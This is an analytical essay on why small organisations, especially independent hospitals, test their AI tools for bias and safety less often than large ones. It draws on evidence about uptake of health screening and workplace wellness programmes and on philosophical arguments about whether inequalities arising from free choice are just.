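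Even in large companies, the people responsible for AI safety often lack staff and time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Managers assign engineers to building the product first, and the people who check it for bias must work within the product team's schedule and budget, so they sometimes run only a superficial test. Most of the studies used interviews, and people who do safety work may be inclined to think it needs more staff. Still, the complaint recurs across many companies and six years of research.

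The same review finds that start-ups face greater difficulties. Their staff understand why testing for bias matters, but a company worried about surviving the year has little time for it and no dedicated team to do it.

Who created a shortage matters to whether it is unjust. A start-up with six employees may be unable to spare anyone. A bank that gives its testers two days before a launch could choose to give them more time, so its customers' complaint is against the bank, not against the distribution of money among firms.

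### Cost and size

Evaluation is largely a fixed cost, so a hospital with fewer patients pays more for each one. In the two-hospital example, the $200,000 comes to $40 for each deteriorating patient at A and $200 at B, which has a fifth as many.

B's disadvantage falls from a factor of 5 to 3.3 if we measure cost per miss avoided, as in the earlier comparison of about $3,300 with $1,000. The gap is smaller because B's tool makes more mistakes, so evaluating it does more good. A poor hospital can have the least financial reason to evaluate its tool even when the medical reason to do so is strongest.

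This arithmetic may explain much of multi-hospital systems' lead. Five hospitals the size of B could share one evaluation and pay $40 per patient, as A does, although each would be relying partly on results from the others' patients. The cost also rises with the number of tools. Hospitals with at least one AI application in 2025 had an average of 9.4 of the 16 that Richwine and colleagues asked about. If each application needed a separate $200,000 evaluation, the total would be nearly $1.9 million. Real costs would vary a lot, since a tool that predicts missed appointments needs less testing than one that predicts sepsis.

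A small hospital also has too few patients, a problem that a grant would not solve. Suppose B wants to know whether its alarm works for an ethnic group that makes up 5% of its patients and 50 of those who deteriorate each year. If the true miss rate for the group is 12%, B should expect 6 misses, but chance could easily produce anything from 2 to 11, which is a measured rate of 4% to 22%. B could not tell a fair tool from a badly biased one. At A, a group with the same miss rate and share of patients would have 250 cases a year, and the likely range would be about 8% to 16%. B could wait five years for as many cases, but it would be using the tool on patients all that time.

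### Expertise

An organisation with the money to buy a testing tool may still lack the ability to use it. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review find that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the knowledge to do it well. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting patients' or customers' sex from the data, which often fails because the remaining data can reveal a person's sex.

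Such tests can be worse than none if they make people trust a faulty system. They also make survey figures hard to interpret, because a hospital with a skilled statistician and one where someone simply ran an automated test would both report having evaluated their models for bias. In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used AI said that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but the members of such a committee may not know how to interpret the results.

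Small organisations probably find a lack of expertise harder to overcome than the price of a single test. A hospital with one AI tool cannot keep a full-time specialist busy, and if it hires a consultant, someone on staff still has to judge whether the consultant did a good job.

### Dependence on the supplier

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Only 23% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had built any models of their own, compared with 55% of those in hospital systems. Nong argues that hospitals with few resources buy models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for quite different patients.

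A hospital can measure how accurate a bought model is without knowing how the model works, but it needs the supplier's help to find out which patients the developer trained the model on, why it fails, and whether an update has changed it since the last test. Product managers who build on other companies' models similarly complained to Smith and colleagues that they cannot see what data or values went into them. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who made their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, an increase so steep that a change in how hospitals filled in the form may account for part of it.

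Depending on a supplier does not always mean less testing. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that had predictive AI and a records system from Epic, the market leader, checked most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other suppliers. Epic may make testing easier, or its customers may already have been better equipped. Either way, a hospital's ability to test its models may depend partly on which records system it chose years earlier for other reasons.

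### Permission to use restricted tools

Some developers release the cyber-defence features of their most advanced models only to selected organisations. They have a good reason, since a model that can help a hospital find weaknesses in its network can also help a criminal find them. But an organisation they have not selected cannot get these features, however much money it has.

A developer that restricts access to a tool for finding software weaknesses will probably prefer organisations with security staff it can vet and trust, which would tend to exclude small ones. This need not leave a small hospital worse off. If the company that makes its software has access, that company can find the weaknesses and fix them for every customer. The restriction also helps to keep the tool away from attackers. The small hospital has a stronger complaint if attackers obtain a similar tool elsewhere, because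 it would then face the same attacks as a large hospital but have weaker defences, however careful it wanted to be.

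## What does individuals' uptake of health programmes show?

A small hospital may leave its AI untested because it lacks money, staff or permission. Offering every hospital free help with testing would presumably remove some of the inequality between them, but it is unclear how much. Health programmes provide some evidence, because governments and employers have long offered them free to individuals and counted who accepts. The comparison is loose, since a person who ignores a screening kit mostly risks their own health, while a hospital that skips a test puts its patients at risk. The uptake figures therefore don't apply to organisations, although some of the reasons people accept or decline might.

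### Bowel cancer screening in England

Every two years, England's National Health Service (NHS) posts a bowel cancer test to everyone aged 50 to 74 registered with a family doctor. Recipients collect a stool sample at home and post it back. Nobody has to pay, travel or ask for the test, yet people in poorer areas return it much less often. NHS England's *Bowel cancer screening standards data report 2023-24* (2025) divides the country's neighbourhoods into fifths by deprivation, a measure that combines income, employment, education, crime and other conditions.

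| Neighbourhoods | Uptake, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 55.8% |
| Second fifth | 62.6% |
| Middle fifth | 68.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 72.4% |
| Least deprived fifth | 75.8% |
| England | 67.6% |

Public health researchers call a steady rise or fall like this a social gradient. Uptake improves at every step, so the problem extends beyond the very poorest areas. Other factors also affect uptake. In London, the least deprived fifth reached only 68.9%, about the same as the middle fifth nationally.

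NHS England's *NHS urges people in their 50s to return bowel screening kits* (2026) reports that overall uptake of bowel screening in England fell to 65.2% in 2024–25. The main reason was probably that the NHS had finished extending the programme to people in their early fifties, who are less likely to respond. Among people aged 60 to 74, the share who were up to date with screening rose. Bowel Cancer UK's *People in their 50s urged to complete bowel cancer screening* (2026) reports that just over half of eligible people in the most deprived areas took part that year. Public Health Scotland's *Scottish bowel screening programme statistics* also shows a gap in uptake, of 22.1 percentage points between Scotland's most and least deprived fifths.

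Whether England's gradient in screening uptake has shrunk depends on the measure. *Effects of evidence-based strategies to reduce the socioeconomic gradient of uptake* (Wardle, von Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that uptake in 2006–09 was 35% in the most deprived fifth and 61% in the least deprived. The gap has since fallen from 26 percentage points to 20. But people in the most deprived fifth were 1.7 times as likely as those in the least deprived to miss out on screening in 2006–09, and 1.8 times as likely in 2023–24. The test and the age range changed in between, so neither comparison is exact.

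### Four changes to the invitation

In 2012 and 2013, Wardle and colleagues ran four trials within the national programme, together called ASCEND, to try to reduce the gradient by changing what the NHS sent people. Each trial randomised by day, so everyone a regional office contacted on a given day received the same version, either the standard material alone or with one addition.

The results below are odds ratios. The odds of taking part are the number of people who do divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with the addition divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means the addition made no difference.

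| Addition | People randomised | Everyone | Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet giving the gist in simple words | 163,525 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Leaflet telling people's own stories | 150,417 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Line saying that the person's own doctors' practice supports screening | 265,434 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Reminder letter with a banner and a short restatement of the offer | 168,480 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

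Neither leaflet had a detectable effect on overall uptake or on the gradient. This was surprising because, in earlier tests, the simple leaflet had improved understanding and the stories had made people more inclined to take part. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the leaflets may have changed people's intentions but not their behaviour. The leaflets were also sent with the standard 13-page booklet, so even the simple one gave people more to read. The stories may have put off some people in the most deprived areas, although the difference between the fifths could be due to chance.

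The doctors' endorsement and the new reminder both raised overall uptake, but only the reminder narrowed the gradient in uptake by deprivation, and its effect was very small. The reminder went to people who had not responded within four weeks. In the most deprived fifth, 14.1% of those sent the new version returned a kit, compared with 13.3% of those sent the old one. In the least deprived fifth, the figures were 34.7% and 34.9%. The researchers had planned the trials around a hoped-for rise of 5 percentage points in the most deprived fifth.

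Still, the reminder was worth adopting. Changing both letters in the NHS computer system cost a one-off £78,000 and added no cost per person screened.

### Raising the average and closing the gap

A health service that wanted only to raise average uptake could have used either letter, but one that wanted to reduce inequality would have needed the reminder. The NHS's change to the test itself shows the difference between these aims more clearly. The old kit required two samples from each of three bowel movements, while its 2019 replacement usually needs only one sample.

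In the ASCEND trials that covered first invitations, uptake among people sent the standard material was 42% to 46% in the most deprived fifth and about 66% in the least deprived. By 2023–24, with the easier kit, the figures were 55.8% and 75.8%. Uptake had risen by around 10 points or more in both groups, but the gap had only narrowed from between 21 and 24 points to 20. Other things changed over that decade, so the new kit may not account for all of the improvement. Wardle and colleagues had hoped that an easier test would reduce inequality. It seems to have done so only slightly, though it probably helped far more people than any of the letters did.

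The same pattern is sharper in US hospitals' testing of AI for bias. Testing became more common between 2023 and 2024, but the gap between members of hospital systems and independent hospitals almost doubled, from 16 to 31 percentage points. A government with a target only for the average rate of testing would have counted that year as a success despite the wider gap.

*Changes to the bowel cancer screening programme standards from 1 April 2025* (2025) adds a separate NHS standard for uptake in the most deprived fifth. The standard doesn't show whether lower uptake in that group is unjust, because that depends partly on how free people were to take part.

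### Why some people don't accept a free offer

Even when a kit is free, other things in a person's life can stop them using it. Wardle and colleagues list stress, a lack of social support and competing demands among the likely reasons for low uptake in deprived areas. *New research explores barriers to taking part in BowelScreen among women*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), describes interviews with 15 women in disadvantaged areas who had not taken part in bowel screening. One of the main influences was what was happening in their lives at the time. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they make it less plausible that people ignore the kit simply because they don't care about cancer.

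Literacy matters because the NHS makes its offer almost entirely in writing. In the most deprived parts of England, up to half of people have only basic literacy or less, and the booklet requires them to weigh numerical risks and benefits. *Uptake patterns and predictors of colorectal cancer screening among adults*, a study of Spain, adds that poor health literacy can make screening seem more dangerous and harder to complete than it is.

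Some people also distrust whoever is making the offer. ARC East of England's *Tackling cancer inequalities in Muslim communities* reports screening rates about 28% lower in South Asian communities than in the general population, and lists trust, culture and religion among the barriers. Clinicians from the same community ran sessions in mosques, after which the share of participants who intended to be screened rose from 68% to 90%. The ASCEND leaflets are a reason not to rely on intentions, but a two-year follow-up using NHS records found improved uptake among the participants.

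Past behaviour predicts uptake better than deprivation does. Among people who received the standard material in the first ASCEND trial, 85% of those who had taken part before took part again, compared with 14% of those who had previously ignored an invitation. When the same offer is sent again, therefore, mostly the same people accept it.

Uptake is often more unequal when programmes demand repeated effort. *Inequalities in reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health in Vietnam*, which used household surveys from 1997 to 2006, found the greatest inequality in services that needed several visits, such as four or more check-ups during pregnancy. Immunisation and exclusive breastfeeding were among the most equal. Exclusive breastfeeding demands a great deal of effort from mothers, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. Repeated clinic visits may also involve travel costs and lost wages.

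Organisations could face similar obstacles, although the health studies did not test this analogy. An organisation with a free toolkit for testing AI would still need someone to install it, run it and interpret the results. The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review who ran every fairness measure without understanding them had the software. A local evaluation that a hospital must repeat after each update seems more like a series of check-ups than a single vaccination.

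### Whether those left behind catch up

Unequal uptake might be temporary. Victora and colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, which *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region* quotes. According to this hypothesis, if a new health programme isn't specially designed to reach the poor, it reaches people of higher status first, and inequality grows. The gap later shrinks as the better-off approach a level beyond which they can hardly improve and poorer people gain more access.

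Recent figures from India fit the second stage. *Assessing progress on the coverage of interventions in the first 1000 days* compares surveys from 2016 and 2021. The share of women who had at least one check-up during pregnancy stayed at about 94% in the richest fifth and rose from 57.9% to 72.1% in the poorest. The share who had four or more rose from 23.2% to 35.8% in the poorest fifth, but the richest fifth was still far ahead at 70.1%.

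Catching up can also take a long time. The English bowel screening programme began in 2006 and still had a 20-point gap in uptake 17 years later. More equal uptake does not guarantee more equal health either. In Vietnam, inequalities in health outcomes generally grew between 1997 and 2006, even though inequalities in the use of services generally fell.

The first stage isn't inevitable either. *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines, Peru* describes how Peruvian policymakers chose to introduce new vaccines in the country's most vulnerable regions first. It also cites a modelling exercise across several countries, which found that starting with the poorest communities would prevent more harm for the money than starting with the easiest to reach.

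The widening gap between US hospital systems and independent hospitals looks like the first stage of Victora's pattern, but two years of data cannot show whether the second stage will follow. The second stage requires the better-off to run out of room to improve, which may not happen in AI safety if new tools keep arriving and each one needs new tests.

### The Illinois wellness trial

Comparing people who join a programme with people who don't can be a very poor way to find out whether it works, as Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) showed at the University of Illinois in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do*. They invited 12,459 employees to join a study, and 4,834 completed the opening survey. They randomly offered 3,300 of these employees a two-year wellness programme and kept the other 1,534 as a comparison group. The programme included a health screening, an online questionnaire about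 habits, and activities such as exercise classes and help with quitting smoking. Employees could take part during paid work time and earn between $50 and $650 for completing everything.

In the first year, 56% of those offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire. They were already healthier in several respects than those who did not. In the 13 months before the study, their medical spending was lower by $115 a month, or about a quarter of the average. They were more likely to have entered a local running event and less likely to be in the bottom quarter of earners. However, they took more sick leave and were less likely to have very high salaries.

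The lowest earners therefore received the rewards less often. Jones and colleagues warn that employers who pay such rewards through lower insurance premiums may shift costs onto low-paid employees in poor health.

The randomised comparison found very little benefit. After a year, the offer had a statistically significant effect on only 2 of 42 outcomes. More employees reported ever having had a health screening, and more believed that management gave priority to health and safety, although the effect on this belief later faded. The offer had no significant effect on medical spending, gym visits, sick leave or productivity, and results up to 30 months were similar. NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, a results page from an American economics research organisation, adds that the offer had no significant effect on clinicians' measurements of employees' physical health after two years. Employees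 who received the offer were more likely to report having a regular doctor (92.2% compared with 86.1%).

Jones and colleagues then analysed their data as if they had never randomised anyone. Joiners spent $104 a month less on medical care than non-joiners, even after adjustment for many differences between the groups. Using the randomised groups, the researchers estimated that joining raised spending by $52 a month, with a margin of error that included zero but excluded a saving as large as $104. The apparent saving therefore came largely from differences between the people who joined and those who didn't.

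One trial at one university does not show that every wellness programme fails. Some groups might have benefited without moving the average, and the people with the most to gain may have declined to join. But employees who turned down the Illinois programme seem to have missed little more than the reward. By contrast, screening for blood in stools reduces deaths from bowel cancer, so low uptake in deprived areas means more people there die of it.

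Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a survey found that hospitals that evaluate their deterioration alarms miss fewer deteriorating patients than those that don't. Hospitals that evaluate tend to be richer, so they may also have more nurses on each ward and might have missed fewer patients anyway. Adjusting for wealth would help, but the Illinois researchers adjusted for much more and still got a misleading answer.

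## What happens when health programmes are offered to organisations?

When a hospital decides whether to test its AI, a few managers make a choice that affects many other people. Health programmes that governments offer to employers are a closer comparison than bowel screening, because the employer decides whether to take part and its decision affects its staff. The research on these programmes is not about AI, but it includes a randomised trial of paying organisations to act.

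### Small employers' programmes and attitudes

Small employers offer fewer health programmes than large ones. *Size Matters* (Jessiman-Perreault, Alberga and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 528 employers in Alberta, Canada, about programmes that can cover topics such as stress, diet and smoking.

| | Under 20 employees | 20–99 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a workplace health programme | 53% | 75% | 83% |
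| Agrees that employers have a responsibility to promote health | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Has the funding for a programme | 44% | 65% | 69% |
| Has the staff | 53% | 65% | 86% |
| Has the time | 56% | 65% | 77% |
| Has the knowledge to plan one | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Has management's support | 73% | 81% | 79% |

The smallest firms are only 5 percentage points less likely than the largest to accept responsibility for employees' health, but they are 30 points less likely to offer a programme and 33 points less likely to have the staff to run one. Jessiman-Perreault and colleagues conclude that small firms see the value of these programmes but lack the capacity to carry them out.

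This is plausible, but the survey may make attitudes look more alike than they are. Managers can easily agree that health matters, and those who never wanted a programme can still say that there was no money for it. Only 26% of the businesses the researchers reached took part. The paper is also inconsistent about knowledge, since the smallest firms know less about health programmes according to its abstract but more according to its results section. The raw answers support the abstract, because the smallest firms scored no higher than the larger ones on any of the eight questions.

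Attitudes differed much more in South Australia. *The role of business size in assessing the uptake* (Taylor, Pilkington and colleagues, 2016) found that 31.0% of firms with under 20 employees thought health promotion programmes belonged in the workplace, compared with 73.9% of firms with more than 200. Half of the small firms were undecided or gave no clear answer. Small firms ran an average of 1.0 health activities and large firms 2.9. The sample included only 42 small firms, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in attitudes.

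The Australian survey also casts some doubt on whether money is what holds small firms back. Large firms were more likely than small ones to name funding as an obstacle (69.5% compared with 42.5%), perhaps because they had tried to do more. About 78% of firms in each size group named time.

The disagreement between the two surveys may be partly due to their different questions. A manager can believe that employers should promote health without thinking that a shop with eight staff needs a programme to do it. Similarly, the manager of a small clinic may agree that medical AI should be safe but think that testing it is the vendor's job.

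### The Thrive at Work trial

If small firms mainly lack capacity, paying them should help. The British government's Work and Health Unit tested this in a trial called Thrive at Work in the West Midlands of England. *Evaluation of an organisational-level monetary incentive to promote the health and wellbeing* (Al-Khudairy, Akram and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Between July and September 2018, the trial recruited 152 firms with 10 to 250 staff, and researchers randomly assigned 38 to each of four groups.

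| Group | Maximum payment per employee | Maximum per firm | Other support | Firms at start | Firms at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High payment | £200 | £10,000 | Toolkit and meetings | 38 | 32 |
| Low payment | £100 | £5,000 | Toolkit and meetings | 38 | 25 |
| No payment | None | None | Toolkit and meetings | 38 | 19 |
| No payment or meetings | None | None | Toolkit | 38 | 24 |

The free toolkit covered mental health, healthy living, and muscle and joint problems, and firms could learn from each other at the meetings. The researchers used the fourth group to check whether the meetings and repeated interviews alone changed the results, and found little or no evidence that they did.

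Firms in the high-payment group received £60 per employee, with no conditions, after the first round of interviews. They could then earn up to £140 more per employee by meeting 43 criteria, and harder criteria paid more. Each firm assessed itself, and an official visited to confirm or correct the assessment. The low-payment group had the same terms at half the rates.

About 11 months later, the researchers interviewed up to 15 randomly chosen employees at each firm. The next table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of each payment compared with no payment. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals. If the researchers' statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

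| Employees who said that their employer... | High payment | Low payment |
|---|---|---|
| Takes positive action on health (main outcome) | +5 (−3 to 21) | +3 (−9 to 17) |
| Gives information on mental health | +17 (0 to 44) | +3 (−18 to 26) |
| Gives information on muscles and joints | +18 (1 to 40) | +5 (−11 to 24) |
| Gives information on lifestyle | +26 (2 to 55) | +17 (0 to 44) |
| Provides mental health activities or services | +12 (−3 to 32) | +5 (−13 to 25) |
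| Provides muscle and joint activities or services | +20 (1 to 47) | +11 (−4 to 37) |
| Provides lifestyle activities or services | +30 (3 to 58) | +31 (3 to 61) |

The effect on the main outcome was small and uncertain. Al-Khudairy and colleagues suggest that the question was too vague, and that so many employees already answered yes at the start that there was little room to improve. There is a fairly good case for giving more weight to the six more specific questions, although researchers can always find reasons to prefer their better results. Answers to all six moved in the right direction, and the larger payment usually had the larger effect. The firms' own records also fit this pattern. The typical high-payment firm met between 11 and 12 of the 43 criteria, compared with 2 for the typical low-payment firm. Even at the higher rate, only 7 of 32 firms met all 43.

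However, neither payment did much to increase employees' efforts to be healthier or how often they took part in health activities, at work or outside it. Their wellbeing did not consistently improve either. Interviewed employees said the activities were not relevant to them, they had no time, or they were already healthy. Some managers had wanted more advice on how to spend the money. According to RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Wellbeing Premium Programme*, which covers the same trial, firms bought things such as staff training, gym subsidies, consultancy, better showers and water bottles.

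Many firms dropped out, and money affected which ones stayed. After the first interviews, when firms learned which group they were in, the high-payment group lost none of its 32 remaining firms, the low-payment group lost 2 of 27, and the unpaid group that had also given interviews lost 7 of 26. If the unpaid firms that left were the least interested in health, the unpaid group would look better than it should, and the trial would underestimate the effect of the payments.

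The trial's payment formula gave the smallest firms the least. A firm with 10 employees could earn at most £2,000 and a firm with 50 could earn £10,000, although writing a health policy takes about as long in both. RAND Europe found that employees in larger firms were more likely to report new information, activities and services. The formula may have contributed, but larger firms probably also had more staff to spare.

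The results apply mainly to willing firms. Akram, Al-Khudairy and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a policy intervention to promote the health and wellbeing*, explain that an earlier British grant scheme had appealed to firms already interested in wellbeing, and that the new payments were meant for the "unconverted". But a firm could join the trial only if it was receptive to making changes whether or not it was paid. Nearly all the firms that told RAND Europe why they declined mentioned a lack of time or capacity, and another major reason was uncertainty about what the programme required.

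Most employers that joined said the payment was not their main motive. This is weak evidence that payments are unnecessary, because firms that needed the money to take part would have had little reason to enter a trial in which half the firms got none.

### Which employees took part

Even when a firm offers a health programme, some of its staff may not use it. Edet, Kudrna and Quinn (2025) reanalysed the Thrive at Work data in *Impact of workforce characteristics and monetary incentives on uptake* to see which employees had used what their employer offered. By the end, 36.1% of employees in the paid firms had used at least one initiative, compared with 33.3% in the unpaid firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

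Only 21.5% of employees aged 55 or over had used an initiative, compared with 34.9% of those aged 17 to 24. After adjustment for other characteristics, the older group's odds of taking part were 56% lower. Edet and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by ethnicity or education, and no sign that the payments worked better for one group than another.

Ethnicity and education may still have made a difference. Among employees with a degree, 40.1% had used an initiative, compared with 29.2% of those with no formal qualifications or unclassified ones. That gap resembles the social gradient in bowel screening, but the second group contained only 48 people. The final sample also included only 33 Black employees. Edet and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect real differences, and that the result for age could be due to chance because they compared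 so many groups.

### Free help that few firms used

*Workplace Health and Wellbeing in Small and Medium Sized Enterprises (SMEs)* (Lloyd, Smeeton and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 firms with 10 to 249 staff in an area of central England where the local authority had been offering firms free help with workplace health for about seven years. In the previous year, about 80% of the firms surveyed had used none of the four services available locally. Uptake across the whole area may have been even lower, since the researchers had to call 1,167 firms to get 100 telephone interviews, and firms that care about health were probably more willing to answer.

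Larger firms took part at a higher rate, even though the help was free. The authority's main programme had attracted 4 of the 30 firms with 50 or more staff (13.3%) and 1 of the 73 smaller firms (1.4%).

The most common reason firms gave for not using the main programme was that they had never heard of it. This makes low uptake harder to interpret, because those firms had not decided against the programme. It also suggests that some of the demand was real. In the same survey, 55% of firms said they needed health checks for their staff, but only 15.5% had used the free ones.

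Other firms thought they did not need help. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed representatives of eight firms and found that those who gave this reason had not rigorously assessed their employees' needs. A hospital that has never tested its deterioration alarm is in the same position if it says the alarm does not need testing.

Firms also expected to spend time or money on the free services. People who promoted the services said that some firms feared enforcement action, or that a health check would reveal problems that were expensive to fix. Organisations could plausibly have the same fear about AI. A bank can go on believing that its lending model is fair until it audits the model and finds that it discriminates, and then the bank has to do something about it.

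Signing up for a programme does not guarantee action either. In New South Wales, Australia, the state government offered employers health checks for their staff, help with writing an action plan, and some money. *Evaluation of Get Healthy at Work, a state-wide workplace health promotion program* (Crane, Bohn-Goldbaum and colleagues, 2019) reports responses from 94 registered businesses after six months. About 35% had not started, 30% had done only the first steps, and 35% had reached the action plan stage.

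Small businesses told the researchers that they had little experience of such programmes and more urgent things to do, although size did not significantly predict which businesses had started. The programme itself caused some of the delay. Advisers were slow to contact businesses that had registered, and a business could get the money only after at least half of its employees had completed a health check. Some never reached that threshold, so businesses that were struggling to take part got no financial help.

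### Voluntary payment models in Medicare

An organisation may also turn down a programme because the terms suit other organisations better. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, has run voluntary payment models for hospitals. In one type, called bundled payment, Medicare sets a target price for an operation and the care that follows it. A hospital can earn a bonus if the total cost is below the target, and may have to pay money back if it is above.

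Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, have reason to be wary of these terms. Their patients may be in worse health and have less help at home, so care after an operation may cost more. In an invented example, two hospitals each perform 200 operations a year, with a target of $25,000 per operation. If the average cost is $24,000 at one hospital and $26,500 at the other, the first gains up to $200,000 and the second could owe $300,000, even if both are equally well run.

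Medicare can limit hospitals' losses or adjust the target to account for patients' health. But if the adjustment is too small, it would be sensible for a safety-net hospital to decline, and declining would not mean that it cared less about good treatment. We can't tell from the arithmetic how many safety-net hospitals decline for this reason.

An offer of free AI testing could have similar terms. If a hospital had to publish its results in exchange for the test, Hospital B would have to report a higher miss rate than Hospital A. B has more to gain medically from the test, but also more to lose by accepting the offer.

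### How far the findings carry over to AI

These findings probably apply best to small organisations that use AI. Like running a health programme, evaluating AI locally has a large fixed cost and needs someone with the time and knowledge to do it. Small firms in Alberta lacked staff and experience, and independent US hospitals may test their AI less often for similar reasons. Expertise is probably a bigger obstacle for AI. Any manager can buy gym memberships, but a manager with a grant for testing an algorithm may not find anyone who can do it properly. A payment like the one that changed employers' behaviour in the West Midlands might therefore have less effect on a small hospital.

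In both cases a manager decides for other people, but employees have to do more afterwards than patients do. Employers offered more when Thrive at Work paid them to, but the programme also needed employees to change their habits, and they did not. Patients do not have to do anything when a hospital fixes its alarm, though nurses still have to respond when it sounds. The trial's failure to change employees' behaviour is therefore a poor reason to expect AI testing to fail. But employees can still go for a run if their firm offers nothing, while patients cannot check the hospital's software themselves.

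AI also changes much faster than health advice. Al-Khudairy and colleagues suggest that a year may have been too short for their payments to improve health, and they mention an earlier health programme that paid for itself only after its third year. A firm can wait that long for a health programme to pay off because advice about exercise will still be sound. A hospital's AI supplier may have replaced the model several times by then, and each new version may need another test. A one-off payment would therefore suit a single purchase, such as a new shower room, better than ongoing AI monitoring.

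The findings are least useful for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Unlike a firm with 15 staff, most of these companies have probably heard of every safety practice they have not adopted, and could pay for many of them. Small firms also face commercial pressure, and one employer in the trial said that health activities could not take priority over work for clients. But an AI developer could lose its customers by delaying a release, which is a bigger risk than a small firm takes by giving up an afternoon for a workshop.

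Failing to adopt AI safety practices could also harm far more people than ignoring a wellness programme. If 80 firms in 100 ignore a free wellness programme, only their own employees lose out, and the Illinois trial suggests that the loss may be small. Each additional firm that joins helps roughly in proportion to the size of its staff. A high rate of adoption among AI developers could be much less reassuring, because one company that skips its safety tests might release a model that helps criminals attack people anywhere, including the customers of companies that tested carefully.

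## Is the inequality just if every organisation was free to adopt?

If no law forces an organisation to test its AI and nobody stops it from doing so, differences in testing between organisations may simply reflect what each one chose. The argument from choice is that unequal adoption is not unjust, because every organisation was free to adopt safety practices and because inequalities resulting from free choices are not unjust.

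People often consider an inequality between individuals just if it results from their free choices. If one sister saves her wages and the other spends hers on holidays, few would call the difference in their savings unjust. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to hospitals and AI companies, because their choices mostly affect other people.

### Two theories that support the argument

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of inequalities that result from choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to his entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature and to what someone else who was entitled to it voluntarily gave or sold them. Any distribution that results is just, however unequal it is. In his most famous example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which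 leaves him $250,000 richer. Nozick sees nothing unjust in that, and he would presumably say the same if Hospital A spent $200,000 on evaluation while Hospital B spent its money on something else.

Luck egalitarians, who hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and not from responsible choice, can reach the same conclusion from a very different starting point. *A Framework for Luck Egalitarianism in Health and Healthcare* gives one common version of the view, on which it is bad if some people are worse off "through no voluntary fault or choice of their own". Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson developed the view in the 1980s. Dworkin wanted people to have equal resources and Arneson wanted them to have equal opportunities for welfare, but all three gave choice a central place. Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being born blind, from option luck, such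 as losing a bet that one could have declined. Someone who loses a fair bet generally has no claim to compensation.

A 2004 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber argues that many people on the left agree with the right that people should live with the consequences of their choices, but disagree with it about other things, including freedom and whether everyone has enough.

Nozick and the luck egalitarians also disagree about unequal starting points. Suppose B serves a poor county and has never had money to spare, while A has wealthy patients and generous donors. Nozick cares about how each hospital got its money, so he thinks B has no complaint about being poor unless somebody robbed or defrauded it, in which case they must put that right. A luck egalitarian would object that most of B's patients did not choose to be poor or to live near a poor hospital. Luck egalitarianism therefore supports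 the argument from choice only between organisations with similar means, such as A and an equally rich hospital that doesn't bother to test.

### What makes a choice voluntary

Whether every organisation was free to adopt depends on what makes a choice voluntary. Nozick holds that a person's choice can be voluntary even if other people have left them with very poor options, as long as those people acted within their rights. He imagines men and women who pair off until only one man and one woman remain. In his view, the last man chooses voluntarily between marrying the last woman and staying single, because everyone else had the right to marry as they did.

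Olsaretti (1998) argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* that this definition contains "fatal mistakes" and that libertarian defences of the free market rely on it. The definition is moralised, meaning that it already includes a judgement about who had the right to do what. If "B declined voluntarily" means only that nobody violated B's rights, then B's voluntary choice cannot be a further reason to think that the outcome is just. Whether the outcome is just depends on which rights B and its patients have, and someone who thinks that B had a right to public funding will not accept that B chose voluntarily. Wysocki (2020) also concludes in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* that a purely rights-based idea of voluntariness is not enough on its own.

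In *The free market, force and choice* (2009), Olsaretti distinguishes voluntariness from freedom. One woman in her example is free to leave a city in the middle of a desert but would die if she tried, so she does not stay voluntarily. Another lives behind an electric fence in a city that has everything she wants. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go.

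On Olsaretti's account, a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, so people cannot make an option unacceptable just by disliking it. She argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that we can hold people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices only if those choices were voluntary.

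### Hospital B's options

On Nozick's account, B declined voluntarily. The price of evaluation was high, but nobody violated B's rights by charging it. The case would be different if the vendor had lied about how well the tool worked, because Nozick regards a sale obtained by fraud as unjust.

Olsaretti's account requires a closer look at B's alternatives. Suppose that B could find $200,000 only by closing a ward. Her standard does not apply directly to a hospital, which has no well-being of its own. But Olsaretti also argues that the moral character of an option can affect whether a choice is voluntary. Closing a ward would be wrong if the patients had nowhere else to go, so it seems reasonable to call that option unacceptable, although she was writing about individuals, not hospitals.

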